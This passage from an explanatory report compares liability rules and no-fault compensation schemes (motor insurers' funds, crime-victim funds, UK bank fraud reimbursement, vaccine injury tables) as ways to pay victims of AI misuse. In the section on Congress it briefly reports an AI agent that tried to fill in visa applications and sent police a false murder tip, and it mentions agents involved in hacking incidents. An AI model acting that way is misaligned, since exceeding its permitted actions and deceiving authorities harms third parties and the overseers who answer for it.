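The bill makes all members of what it calls the chain of development jointly liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and they can then divide the cost among themselves. The chain can include the company that trained the original model, companies that substantially fine-tuned it, and whoever released the weights, but only if they meet the definition of a frontier developer. A hobbyist who strips out the safeguards does not. The bill also exempts independent deployers, distributors, cloud providers and universities, though victims can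 still sue them under other laws. When someone misuses an altered open-weight model, the original developer will often be the only member of the chain.

A separate clause makes the developer of an open-weight model liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or of any model derived from them, for five years after release. Because the harm must be foreseeable, some of the arguments from a negligence case still apply. But a developer could hardly claim that nobody would remove the safeguards, when thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already online. The five-year limit may not end the developer's liability, because the bill's general liability clause has no time limit. A victim harmed in the sixth year could argue that the general clause still applies, and the developer would reply that the specific clause overrides it.

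Developers could not argue in their defense that the AI acted on its own, or use contracts to pass liability on to their customers. Victims would have six years from discovering the injury to sue. A state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute did not include compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, so victims of a bankrupt developer would still go unpaid.

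The pensioner's case meets almost none of the bill's requirements. A model that only imitates voices probably isn't a frontier model, and her $10,000 loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. Adding other people's losses to hers wouldn't be enough. People reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025, which would fall short of the $1 billion threshold even if a single model had caused all of them and a court treated stolen money as damaged property. The bill is much better suited to an attack that shuts down a power grid.

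### The European Union's product liability law

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, people harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Article 4 counts software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, so a model released in 2025 would seem to stay under the old rules, however long people go on using it.

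Victims will sue under national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Member states can't make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. For example, they can decide whether a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

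Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Charging nothing isn't enough to qualify, because commercial supply can be free of charge under Article 4(7). A company that gives away a model and sells a hosted version is very likely engaged in commercial activity, while a university laboratory that publishes its research very likely is not.

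Research models from large companies are harder to classify. Microsoft charged nothing for VibeVoice, but it also sells cloud computing that people can use to run speech models. If it released a similar model in 2027, a court could reasonably decide either way on whether the release was part of a commercial activity. The directive's preamble says that posting software in an open repository doesn't put it on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity, but it doesn't settle whether a release like this one would count.

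**Defects and deliberate misuse.** A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The speech company would argue that its model did what a good speech model should, and that a knife isn't defective just because someone uses it in a robbery. The victim could reply that voice-cloning fraud is foreseeable and that the public is entitled to expect some protection against it. She would have a stronger case if the company had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, because Article 10 would then require the court to presume a defect unless the company proved otherwise.

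The argument that a misused model is no more defective than a misused knife will probably succeed for an ordinary speech model. But if a court did find a misused model defective, Article 13 would stop the developer from paying less on the ground that a criminal also contributed to the harm. An agent that malfunctions and deletes a user's family photographs fits the directive much better.

Developers have another defence if they released the model with working safeguards and somebody else removed them. Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. The defence doesn't cover substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, which Article 4(5) defines to include changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Most open licences let anyone modify the model, so a victim's lawyer could argue that the developer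 consented to every altered copy. A court might well decide that general permission to adapt a model isn't consent to removing its safeguards, particularly if the licence forbids harmful uses.

**Other companies that may have to pay.** Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. This could include a firm that sells a heavily altered medical chatbot, but not a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free with no commercial purpose.

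If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, Article 8(3) lets her ask a distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied it. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. It is uncertain whether a site like Hugging Face, which hosts files that other people upload, counts as a distributor. A victim who doesn't know which model harmed her also can't know which distributor to ask.

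Article 6 allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover stolen money. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked company can't. If the fraud left the pensioner with a diagnosed illness, she might claim for her treatment, but not for the $10,000, because the illness didn't cause that loss. The subject of a fake sexual image could have a better claim if the image caused a medically recognised psychological injury and she could prove that the model was defective.

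The directive makes parts of a claim easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect or a causal link in some technically difficult cases. These rules help a victim who already knows which company to sue.

If victims get nothing because nobody is liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate them through existing schemes for particular sectors or through new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue". That wording points towards levies or compulsory insurance.

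Article 8(5) allows member states to act but does not require them to, and it covers only damage from defective products. The pensioner's case would not involve a defective product, and the loss would probably not be of the right kind either. If a member state did set up a scheme, Article 5 would help the state recover money, because that article lets anyone who has legally taken over a victim's claim pursue the manufacturer.

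The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made some negligence-type claims easier to prove by giving victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* mentions the withdrawal but also suggests that Europe's product liability rules don't cover AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with the new product liability directive, since that directive covers software. National law still governs fault-based claims, and it varies widely. French courts, for example, are more willing than German ones to compensate purely financial losses.

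### Proposals in Congress and the states

American legislators took up AI liability in earnest in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. At a hearing on 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360: *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). By the next day, two of them, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026: *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

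Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, followed on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that it would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. That would matter to people who never used the developer's product and have no contract with the developer. But both proposals concern agents, and the pensioner's thief used a speech model and made the call himself, so neither would obviously help her.

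Senate leaders have been negotiating a broader bill that would impose a "duty of care" on AI developers. In tort law, a victim can enforce a duty of care by suing. Under the version of the bill that a Senate aide and a lobbyist described to Reuters, the government would enforce it, and the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters via Ya Libnan, 2026).

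*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. The details of that clause could matter a great deal to victims, because American negligence law is mostly state law. If the override blocked ordinary negligence claims, victims would lose the one route that clearly exists now, and a duty that only the government could enforce would not replace it.

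The White House has not embraced liability in the same way. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his own party. In September, President Trump said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 took this as a hint that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules (*美参议院酝酿AI监管立法*, 2026). The administration went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House ordered leading AI companies to disclose such incidents and help the affected organisations repair any damage. Some victims may benefit from that help, but the order covers the companies'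 own rogue agents, not strangers' use of downloaded models.

State laws and bills are mostly narrower. Ramakrishnan lists a California law that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and similar bills in Florida and Michigan that focus on children. California also bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

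The main argument for these measures is deterrence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, defends state liability law against proposals for a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. He was answering Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who argues that different rules in each state would slow innovation and burden small developers. Frazier also argues that courts shouldn't apply ordinary tort law while the industry's norms are still forming.

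The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy also warns that jurors may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible, and that AI companies may then be unable to buy liability insurance. The richest companies could pay claims themselves, but their smaller competitors might not be able to. Kahn adds that strict liability could limit open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

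## Funds that pay for missing drivers, criminals and fraudsters

Victims who can collect from neither the stranger nor the developer need somebody else to pay. Motor insurers have the longest experience with this problem, because a driver who injures someone and speeds away leaves the victim with nobody to sue. Britain's insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) in 1946 to pay people injured by uninsured drivers, and it now also pays people injured by drivers nobody can find. Governments run funds for victims of violent crime, and since 2024 British banks have had to repay most victims of one common kind of fraud.

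### A hit-and-run claim from crash to payment

Suppose a car knocks down a cyclist in Leeds one night and doesn't stop. She spends three nights in hospital with a broken hip, and her £900 bicycle is beyond repair. A court would value the injury at £40,000 but hold her a quarter to blame because she was riding without lights.

A victim of an untraced driver can claim under the *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), a contract between the Motor Insurers' Bureau and the transport secretary. The victim submits a form and, if the bureau asks, must report the crash to the police and cooperate with them. The time limit for claiming is the same as for suing an identified driver. The bureau then makes all reasonable enquiries at its own cost. If they point to a possible culprit, the bureau can require the victim to sue that person, provided it covers the victim's reasonable costs, and it controls how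 the victim runs the case.

If the driver is never found, the bureau decides whether he would probably have been liable. The scheme still requires fault, so the cyclist has to win something like a negligence case without a defendant. She gets nothing if the evidence suggests that the driver was careful and she swerved in front of him.

The bureau awards what a court would have awarded, so she gets £30,000 for her injury after a reduction of a quarter for her own fault. The same reduction brings her bicycle claim to £675, and the bureau deducts a fixed £400 from that, leaving £275. It pays for the bicycle only because somebody in the crash suffered a significant injury, which the agreement defines as death, at least two nights in hospital or at least three outpatient sessions. The bureau doesn't pay for any loss that her own insurance covers, even if she forgot to claim in time.

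The bureau must give its evidence and reasons in writing, and pay within 14 days once she accepts. If she disagrees, she has six weeks to appeal to an arbitrator, a senior barrister from a standing panel. If she has won a judgment against a driver who hasn't paid, the bureau can make her sign the judgment over. The bureau then keeps what it collects from him, up to the amount it paid her, and gives her the rest.

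### What the British fund costs

In 2024 the bureau received 14,712 new hit-and-run claims and 8,206 claims involving uninsured drivers, according to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. It settled the claims of more than 34,000 people and paid them over £400 million. The average was roughly £12,000 each, though a small number of people who need lifelong care probably received a large share of the total. The time to settle a claim fell from 320 days to 271 over the year.

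Motor insurers fund the bureau through a levy. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, put the levy for 2024 at £507 million in its *Motor Insurance Claims Analysis* (2025). That was £13.60 per insured vehicle, or 2.2 per cent of the average premium. The full cost is somewhat higher because insurers also pay some of these claims directly. The levy for 2026 is £533.1 million.

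Very little of the money comes back from the people who caused the harm. MIB's *Business Plan 2026* budgets for £456.3 million in claims and £18 million in recoveries, or about 4p for every pound paid out. The culprits repay even less than that, because the recoveries for 2024 included money from the bureau's foreign counterparts for crashes involving foreign cars. There is no reason to expect to recover a larger share from anonymous users of AI models.

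The levy stays affordable partly because uninsured driving is fairly rare in Britain. The bureau estimates that about 300,000 uninsured cars are on the road each day, according to TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026). Britain has about 37 million vehicles eligible for insurance, so the uninsured share is probably around one per cent, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

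### The European rule and the German fund

Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009) requires every EU country to have a body that compensates people for injuries and damage caused by unidentified or uninsured vehicles, at least up to the limits of compulsory insurance. For injuries, those limits must be at least €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident.

Victims can apply directly to the body, which must give them a reasoned reply. A country can't require them to prove first that the person liable is unable or unwilling to pay. Without this rule, a victim might spend two years and several thousand euros on a lawsuit just to establish that the driver has no money.

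The German fund is run by an association, Verkehrsopferhilfe, and insurers contribute according to the number and type of vehicles they cover. It treats hit-and-run victims less generously than the British fund does. Under the 2023 text of the law, the victim of an unidentified driver can claim for pain and suffering only if the injury is so serious that refusing would be grossly unfair. The victim also bears the first €500 of any property damage (Verkehrsopferhilfe, *§ 12 PflVG*, 2023).

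The fund doesn't pay for damage to a car if nobody was badly hurt. According to the German motoring club ACE, this is because owners can insure their own cars at a reasonable price. The law also excludes damage to railways, roads, power supplies and telecommunications networks. An AI fund with the same exclusion would not compensate the operator of a hacked power grid. A legislature might well want that, since one such claim could empty the fund before any individual got paid.

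### Cover that American drivers buy for themselves

Most American drivers rely on uninsured-motorist cover, which is part of their own car insurance. If an uninsured or unidentified driver injures a policyholder, her insurer pays what that driver would have owed, up to the limit she chose. About twenty states require drivers to buy this cover. American drivers need such protection more than British drivers do. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that 15.4 per cent of American drivers were uninsured in 2023.

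The amount a victim can collect depends on the insurance she bought. If two people each suffer an $80,000 injury, one might receive the full $80,000 and the other only $25,000 because he chose a cheaper policy. A pedestrian who has no car and doesn't live with a relative who has one may have no cover at all. New York keeps a separate fund for such people.

The choice between a levy and self-protection matters less on the road, because most people who pay for motor insurance could either cause a crash or be hurt in one. That overlap mostly disappears with AI. The pensioner will never run a speech model, so if she had to buy her own protection, she would be paying for a risk that other people create and profit from.

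Such protection exists on a small scale. Some American insurers offer cover for online fraud as an addition to home insurance. Policies vary in whether they cover money the buyer was tricked into sending or only money taken without her knowledge. Few people would think to buy this cover before they needed it, and those with the least savings are the least likely to buy it.

### Guarding against invented culprits

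A fund that pays victims when the culprit can't be found gives people a reason to invent one. A driver who backs into a pillar can claim that a stranger hit his parked car and left. Britain and Germany limit property claims partly for this reason. A dent doesn't show who caused it, whereas a serious injury leaves hospital records, and few people would injure themselves that badly to win a claim.

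MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement* explains that the bureau can also require a police report, partly to discourage false claims, since most people are warier of lying to the police than to an insurer. For damaged property, the bureau normally also asks for a detailed repair invoice and proof that the claimant paid it, or else an expert's report or a chance to inspect the damage.

Several American states go further and require physical contact. In California, a person can claim for a crash caused by an unidentified driver only if the other vehicle touched her or her car. She must also report the crash to the police within 24 hours and send her insurer a sworn statement within the next 30 days. The contact rule excludes drivers who fall asleep, hit a tree and falsely blame another car, but it also excludes honest people whom another car did force off the road. Ohio accepts independent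 evidence, such as a witness, in place of contact. The British agreement covers injuries that arise from the use of a vehicle, without requiring contact, and leaves the bureau to judge the evidence.

None of these checks is easy to apply to a cloned voice. A dishonest claimant could make the recording herself in a few minutes, for almost no money, using the same kind of model she blames, then send the money to a friend's account and report it stolen. The FCA found that motor insurers already see a mild version of this, with claimants using generative AI to fake pictures of damaged cars. Because bank records are much harder to forge than audio, a fund for AI fraud would have to rely mainly on records of where the money went.

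### Funds for victims of violent crime

Ordinary liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. Motor funds have had to address this gap. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), the English Court of Appeal made the bureau pay a security officer whom an uninsured driver had dragged along the road while escaping. Germany's fund also pays when a driver hurts someone deliberately and the insurer refuses to. An AI fund would need a similar rule, because much of the worst misuse of open-weight models is deliberate.

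Unless a car was involved, most victims of deliberate harm have to turn to funds for victims of violent crime, which pay people whose attackers have disappeared or have no money.

Britain has used taxes to compensate victims of violent crime since 1964. The Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, which runs the fund in England, Scotland and Wales, pays fixed sums of £1,000 to £250,000 for listed injuries. It can add money for lost earnings and care, with the total award capped at £500,000. The police don't have to catch the attacker, but the victim must report the crime, normally apply within two years and show that the attack probably happened.

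The Dutch fund pays people who suffer serious physical or mental injury from a deliberate violent crime, and relatives of those killed or permanently injured. The justice ministry finances it. A committee decides what is fair, using a published list of injuries, and won't pay for a loss the victim can recover elsewhere.

American states run their own programmes for crime victims, which pay for medical bills, counselling, lost wages and funerals. Criminals supply much of the money. Under a 1984 law, fines from federal offenders go into a national fund that supports the state programmes. The fund's income depends heavily on a few very large corporate fines. Deposits fell from more than $6 billion in the 2017 budget year to less than half a billion in the next.

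None of these funds normally repays stolen money. Cost is the most obvious reason. The state programmes together pay victims a few hundred million dollars a year, so covering the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2025 could make them dozens of times more expensive. Officials would also find it harder to check a story about a vanished investment than a hospital record, and a promise of repayment might make some people less careful with their money. The exclusion also reflects a moral judgement that injured people have the first claim on public funds. That is reasonable, but it means that someone who loses her life savings gets nothing while someone with a fairly minor injury gets paid.

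Limiting compensation to violent crime also excludes some victims whose harm isn't financial. The British scheme covers physical attacks, sexual assaults and threats that make a person fear immediate violence. If a stranger uses an altered image model to make sexual pictures of a teenager and posts them online, this may not count as an attack or threat under the scheme, however badly she suffers. In 2022, a public inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended that ministers extend the scheme to online abuse.

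### Making banks repay victims of fraud

Since 7 October 2024, British law has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money by bank transfer. The industry calls this "authorised push payment" fraud, because the customer herself orders the payment. The rule covers these transfers however the fraudster deceived the customer, whether with a cloned voice or a forged letter.

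The victim's bank repays her, normally within five business days, and then collects half from the bank that received the money. The receiving bank, which used to have little financial reason to care whether a new customer was a thief, now loses money each time it opens an account for one. Both banks can try to recover the stolen funds, but the victim doesn't have to wait for them.

The most that banks have to repay is £85,000 per claim, which the Payment Systems Regulator expected to cover more than 99 per cent of cases. They can deduct up to £100. The victim must claim within 13 months of her last payment to the fraudster. There are several ways to fall outside the rule:

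- the money left the country, or the victim paid by card, cheque, cash or cryptocurrency;
- the victim took part in the fraud or is really in a dispute with a genuine seller;
- she was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning from her bank about that payment.

Gross negligence means far more than an ordinary lapse, and the bank has to prove it. The bank can't use this exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the fraud harder to resist. Age alone doesn't make someone vulnerable, but a recent bereavement or the early stages of dementia could.

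The Payment Systems Regulator reports that banks returned 86 per cent of the money lost in covered cases during the rule's first three months. They had returned about two-thirds of losses in 2023, when repayment was mostly voluntary. The earlier figure included some cases that the new rule would exclude, so the improvement is probably smaller than the difference between the two figures.

It's harder to tell whether the rule has reduced fraud. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, counted about £257 million in losses from this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025, 12 per cent more than a year earlier. The number of cases fell, but bigger investment frauds drove up the total losses. Fraudsters were meanwhile getting better tools. These figures don't show that the rule made banks more effective or that it made their customers careless.

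Lawmakers could bring technology companies into such a scheme. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that an online platform would have to repay a bank that had reimbursed a victim if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. A country could apply the same idea to a website that keeps offering a voice model after learning that thieves favour it. But the bank would first have to connect a particular theft to that model.

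### What motor funds have that an AI fund would lack

Motor funds handle exceptions in a system that usually works. The bureau received about 23,000 new claims in 2024, while just 12 British insurers received 2.8 million in 2023. The insurers' figure includes minor claims, such as those for broken windscreens, so the two figures don't cover similar injuries, but they do show how seldom motorists need the fund. In thefts that use cloned voices, the culprit may normally be unidentified, and a fund would then have to handle most claims.

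Every car has a number plate and a registered keeper. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) has a database of about 42 million insurance policies, so it can look for cars that don't appear to have one. MIB says it sent 961,844 letters in 2024 to people it suspected of driving uninsured, and that 627,053 of them then sorted out their insurance. Police officers can check a plate at the roadside and seize the car.

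No comparable register exists for people who run AI models. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of some high-risk systems, and a government could extend such a register to every business that offers a powerful agent to the public. This would help the victims of a badly run business. But police could not easily spot an unregistered person running a speech model on a home computer, the way they can spot a car without a number plate.

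Motor funds depend on compulsory insurance, which pays for the great majority of crashes directly and provides a list of companies that can share the cost of the rest. No country appears to require everyone who runs an AI model to carry insurance, and some insurers are becoming less willing to cover the risk.

Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that several large American insurers began asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of business cover, including cover for professional mistakes. It applies to claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. AIG and Great American followed. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has published optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies, available from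 January 2026.

Insurers that are allowed to use an exclusion don't have to put it in every policy, so these moves don't make AI uninsurable. Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb sell specialised cover, although Afroze describes the market as fragmented, costly and out of reach for many organisations. Even without an exclusion, many businesses may have less protection than they think. General liability policies often leave out software, professional error policies may not cover injuries, and cyber insurance usually covers stolen data but not an agent's bad decisions.

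Insurers are understandably cautious. They price car insurance from decades of crashes, but last year's figures for AI agents may be of little use in pricing the risks of this year's models. Afroze also points to adverse selection, where the firms with the weakest safeguards are the keenest to buy insurance. If premiums rise to match, careful firms leave and the remaining customers are riskier still. Compulsory cover would keep the careful firms in, but it would achieve little if no insurer were willing to sell it.

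Afroze proposes that firms insure each other, as shipowners have done since 1855 through mutual clubs that now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. AI suppliers and the organisations that use their systems would have to join a pool for their industry once they passed a certain size. One suggested threshold is 10,000 AI hiring decisions a year. A victim would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then pursue any member that had broken the rules.

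A pool whose members cover one another's liabilities could work well for a bank's faulty lending system or a hospital's diagnostic tool. It would do little about untraceable misuse of open-weight models, because the person misusing the model doesn't belong to a pool. Members could agree to pay for harm caused by outsiders too, as honest motorists do for hit-and-run drivers, but shipowners' clubs exist to cover their own members' liabilities, and an AI pool would need a law to make it do more. That law would also have to settle how to divide the cost, as any levy must.

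A crash has a time and a place, and usually leaves skid marks, a damaged vehicle or an injured person. Everybody agrees that a vehicle was involved even if nobody saw its number plate. The pensioner knows that she lost $10,000 after a telephone call, but not whether she heard a cloned voice or a good impressionist. If a fund paid only for harm by AI, she would first have to show that AI was involved. If it covered only open-weight models, she would also have to show that the model was open-weight. The British bank rule avoids the difficult question of what standard of proof such claims should meet.

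The motor industry now faces a problem that AI funds would share. When a self-driving car crashes, the person in it may have done nothing wrong. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) plans to press the government for a right to recover its costs from the manufacturer if the vehicle was at fault, so that ordinary motorists don't end up paying for failures of technology. Manufacturers can afford to pay, unlike most uninsured drivers, so this could bring in far more per case than the bureau recovers now.

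An AI fund could seek the same right against original developers. It would pay the victim first and then pursue the developer, using evidence from many similar claims. This right would help most when a model malfunctions. When a stranger misuses a model that worked as designed, the fund's claim would be as weak as the victim's, unless the legislature also changed the rules on when developers are liable.

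### The pensioner's claim under each scheme

Of these schemes, only the bank rule would reliably return the pensioner's $10,000, even if a legislature extended the motor funds to AI and kept their other rules.

| Scheme | Who bears the cost | What the pensioner would get |
|---|---|---|
| AI fund with the British motor rules | Insured deployers, through their insurers | Nothing, because she has no injury or damaged property |
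| Cover she buys for herself | The pensioner and other customers | Up to her policy limit, if she bought it beforehand and it covers payments she made herself |
| Violent-crime fund | Taxpayers, or offenders through fines | Nothing for the stolen money |
| Afroze's mutual pools | AI suppliers and business users | Probably nothing, because the thief isn't a member |
| British bank reimbursement | Her bank and the thief's bank, half each | Nearly all of it, unless an exception applies |

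She lives in the United States, where the law protects bank customers mainly against transfers they didn't authorise, and she authorised this one. If she lived in Britain and had sent £7,500 to a British account, she could expect at least £7,400 back within about a week, with each bank paying half. She wouldn't have to find the thief, identify the model or prove that a machine had made the voice. The bank might argue that she should have rung her grandson first, but an ordinary failure to check wouldn't amount to gross negligence, particularly when she believed a frightened relative was pleading with her.

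The rule covers only bank transfers, and thieves can be expected to notice this. If the caller had told her to withdraw the money and hand it to a courier, she would not be reimbursed, even though the fraud would be just as serious and involve the same speech model.

Victims who never sent anyone money would need a different scheme. Suppose someone uses an altered open-weight model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient has a stroke that doctors would otherwise have treated in time. A fund with the British motor rules would suit her much better than it suits the pensioner, because she has a severe physical injury and the medical records to prove it. She would have to show that the attacker would have been liable to her, which is easier than showing that the hospital or the model's developer was careless. A violent-crime fund might refuse her because nobody attacked her physically.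 Both kinds of fund would probably refuse the teenager in the fake sexual pictures unless she had a recognised injury and the rules covered harm done online.

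## Vaccine injury schemes: payment without fault in exchange for legal protection

The British motor fund pays an injured cyclist only if the missing driver would probably have been liable. Vaccine injury schemes don't require anyone to be liable, because even a properly made and correctly given vaccine occasionally injures someone. The best-known scheme, the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, also shields manufacturers from most lawsuits. In exchange, victims get an easier way to claim compensation, which is funded by a small tax on each dose. At least one scholar has proposed a similar scheme for AI.

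### Why Congress made the bargain

In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents came to blame their children's disabilities on the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), families filed nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When it had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

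Many families also complained that suing was too expensive and difficult, even when a vaccine had caused the injury. Some parents were already refusing to vaccinate their children, and officials feared that more would follow. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme it created began taking claims in 1988.

### A claim from injection to award

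Suppose a teacher gets a flu vaccine at a pharmacy, and ten days later her legs go weak. Her doctors diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and she misses eight months of work.

She must petition the US Court of Federal Claims before she can sue the manufacturer for more than $1,000. She normally has three years from her first symptom to file, and her petition names the health secretary as the opposing party. The injury must be serious, which usually means its effects have lasted more than six months. A "special master", a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the case.

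Her claim is fairly easy because of the vaccine injury table, a list in federal regulations that matches each vaccine with certain injuries and the time in which they must appear. These are some of the entries as of August 2026 in the eCFR's *Vaccine injury table*, which comes from a continuously updated online version of the regulations:

| Vaccine | Injury | When the first symptom must appear |
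|---|---|---|
| Flu, hepatitis B and several others | Severe allergic reaction | Within 4 hours |
| Nearly all injected vaccines | Shoulder injury from the injection | Within 48 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Brain inflammation or dysfunction | 5 to 15 days |
| Rotavirus | Bowel obstruction of a particular kind | 1 to 21 days |
| Flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome | 3 to 42 days |
| Rubella | Chronic arthritis | 7 to 42 days |

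The teacher's symptoms began on day ten, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused them. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving that something else, such as an infection, was the more likely cause. She doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

If her symptoms had begun on day 50, she could still have claimed, but she would have had to prove causation herself, typically with medical records and an expert witness. The Federal Register (2017) calls this route "causation-in-fact".

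The definitions behind the table are strict. A shoulder injury counts only if the patient had no earlier problem in that shoulder that would explain it, the pain stays in that shoulder, and nothing else explains the symptoms. Officials have also changed the time limits. The original *Vaccine Injury Table* in the U.S. Code allowed 24 hours for a severe allergic reaction to the DTP vaccine to begin, and the current one allows four.

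If the teacher wins, she can recover her medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. With $60,000 in medical bills, $45,000 in lost pay and $150,000 for pain, she would receive $255,000. The total has no cap, but families of people who die get a fixed $250,000. Congress set both $250,000 amounts in the 1980s and never linked them to inflation, which has since cut their value by about two-thirds. The programme also pays her lawyer, usually even if she loses.

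If she accepts the court's judgment, she gives up her right to sue the manufacturer. If she rejects it, whether she won or lost, she can sue in an ordinary court, where the 1986 Act limits what she can argue.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that administers the programme. The tax is therefore 75 cents on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

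### How many claims succeed

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people had filed 30,096 petitions with the programme by 1 August 2026. The court had decided 26,670 of them, dismissing 13,360 and finding 13,310, about half, eligible for payment.

That figure understates a typical claimant's chances. In 2011 and 2012 the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, mostly from families who believed vaccines had caused their children's autism, after examining the theory and finding no credible evidence for it. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that the court has decided, 74 per cent succeeded. HRSA says that about one claim was paid per million doses distributed over that period, though its own totals give nearly two.

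About 59 per cent of the successful petitions in that later group ended in a settlement. The government conceded another 36 per cent, and only 5 per cent won a contested decision. HRSA stresses that a settlement isn't a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. So in most compensated cases, the two sides agree on a sum to avoid the risk and expense of litigating, and nobody officially decides whether the vaccine was the cause.

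The programme is slower than Congress intended. The Act gives a special master 240 days to decide a petition, with limited exceptions, but petitions now take two to three years on average. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, attributes part of the delay to a legal limit of eight special masters. Petitions averaged 466 a year in the decade to 2014 and 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025. The increase may be partly because officials added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017.

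The programme also still needs lawyers. It has paid out about $5.67 billion, including roughly $650 million for legal fees and costs. In the 2025 budget year, it spent about 45 cents on these for every dollar it awarded to claimants. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but the parties can still spend years arguing about causation. In a claim over an AI model that nobody can identify, causation would probably be harder to settle than fault.

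### Pressure on the table in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that the programme suffered from "inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. KFF notes that he offered no evidence. He wants the programme to cover more injuries, including autism, and advocates linked to him have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions.

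Such additions could exhaust the programme's trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. If officials added a common condition and 50,000 families received $100,000 each, the bill would be $5 billion. But the secretary can't change the table without first giving an expert commission at least 90 days to review the change and then giving the public 180 days to comment. The table's last major revision was in 2017.

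Other reformers want Congress to appoint more special masters and raise the $250,000 caps, but none of their bills had advanced by May 2026. In October, Kennedy announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries and payments to doctors who report suspected cases. Neither measure changes who can claim. *HHS launches new major vaccine injury initiative*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, says the programme faces a "funding crisis". But the problems it describes are delay and outdated caps, and KFF's figures show that the fund took in more in 2025 ($363 million) than it spent ($314 million).

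Whoever controls the vaccine injury table largely decides who gets paid. A similar table for AI injuries would attract the same lobbying, and there would be far less medical evidence to settle disputes.

### How *Bruesewitz* widened the protection

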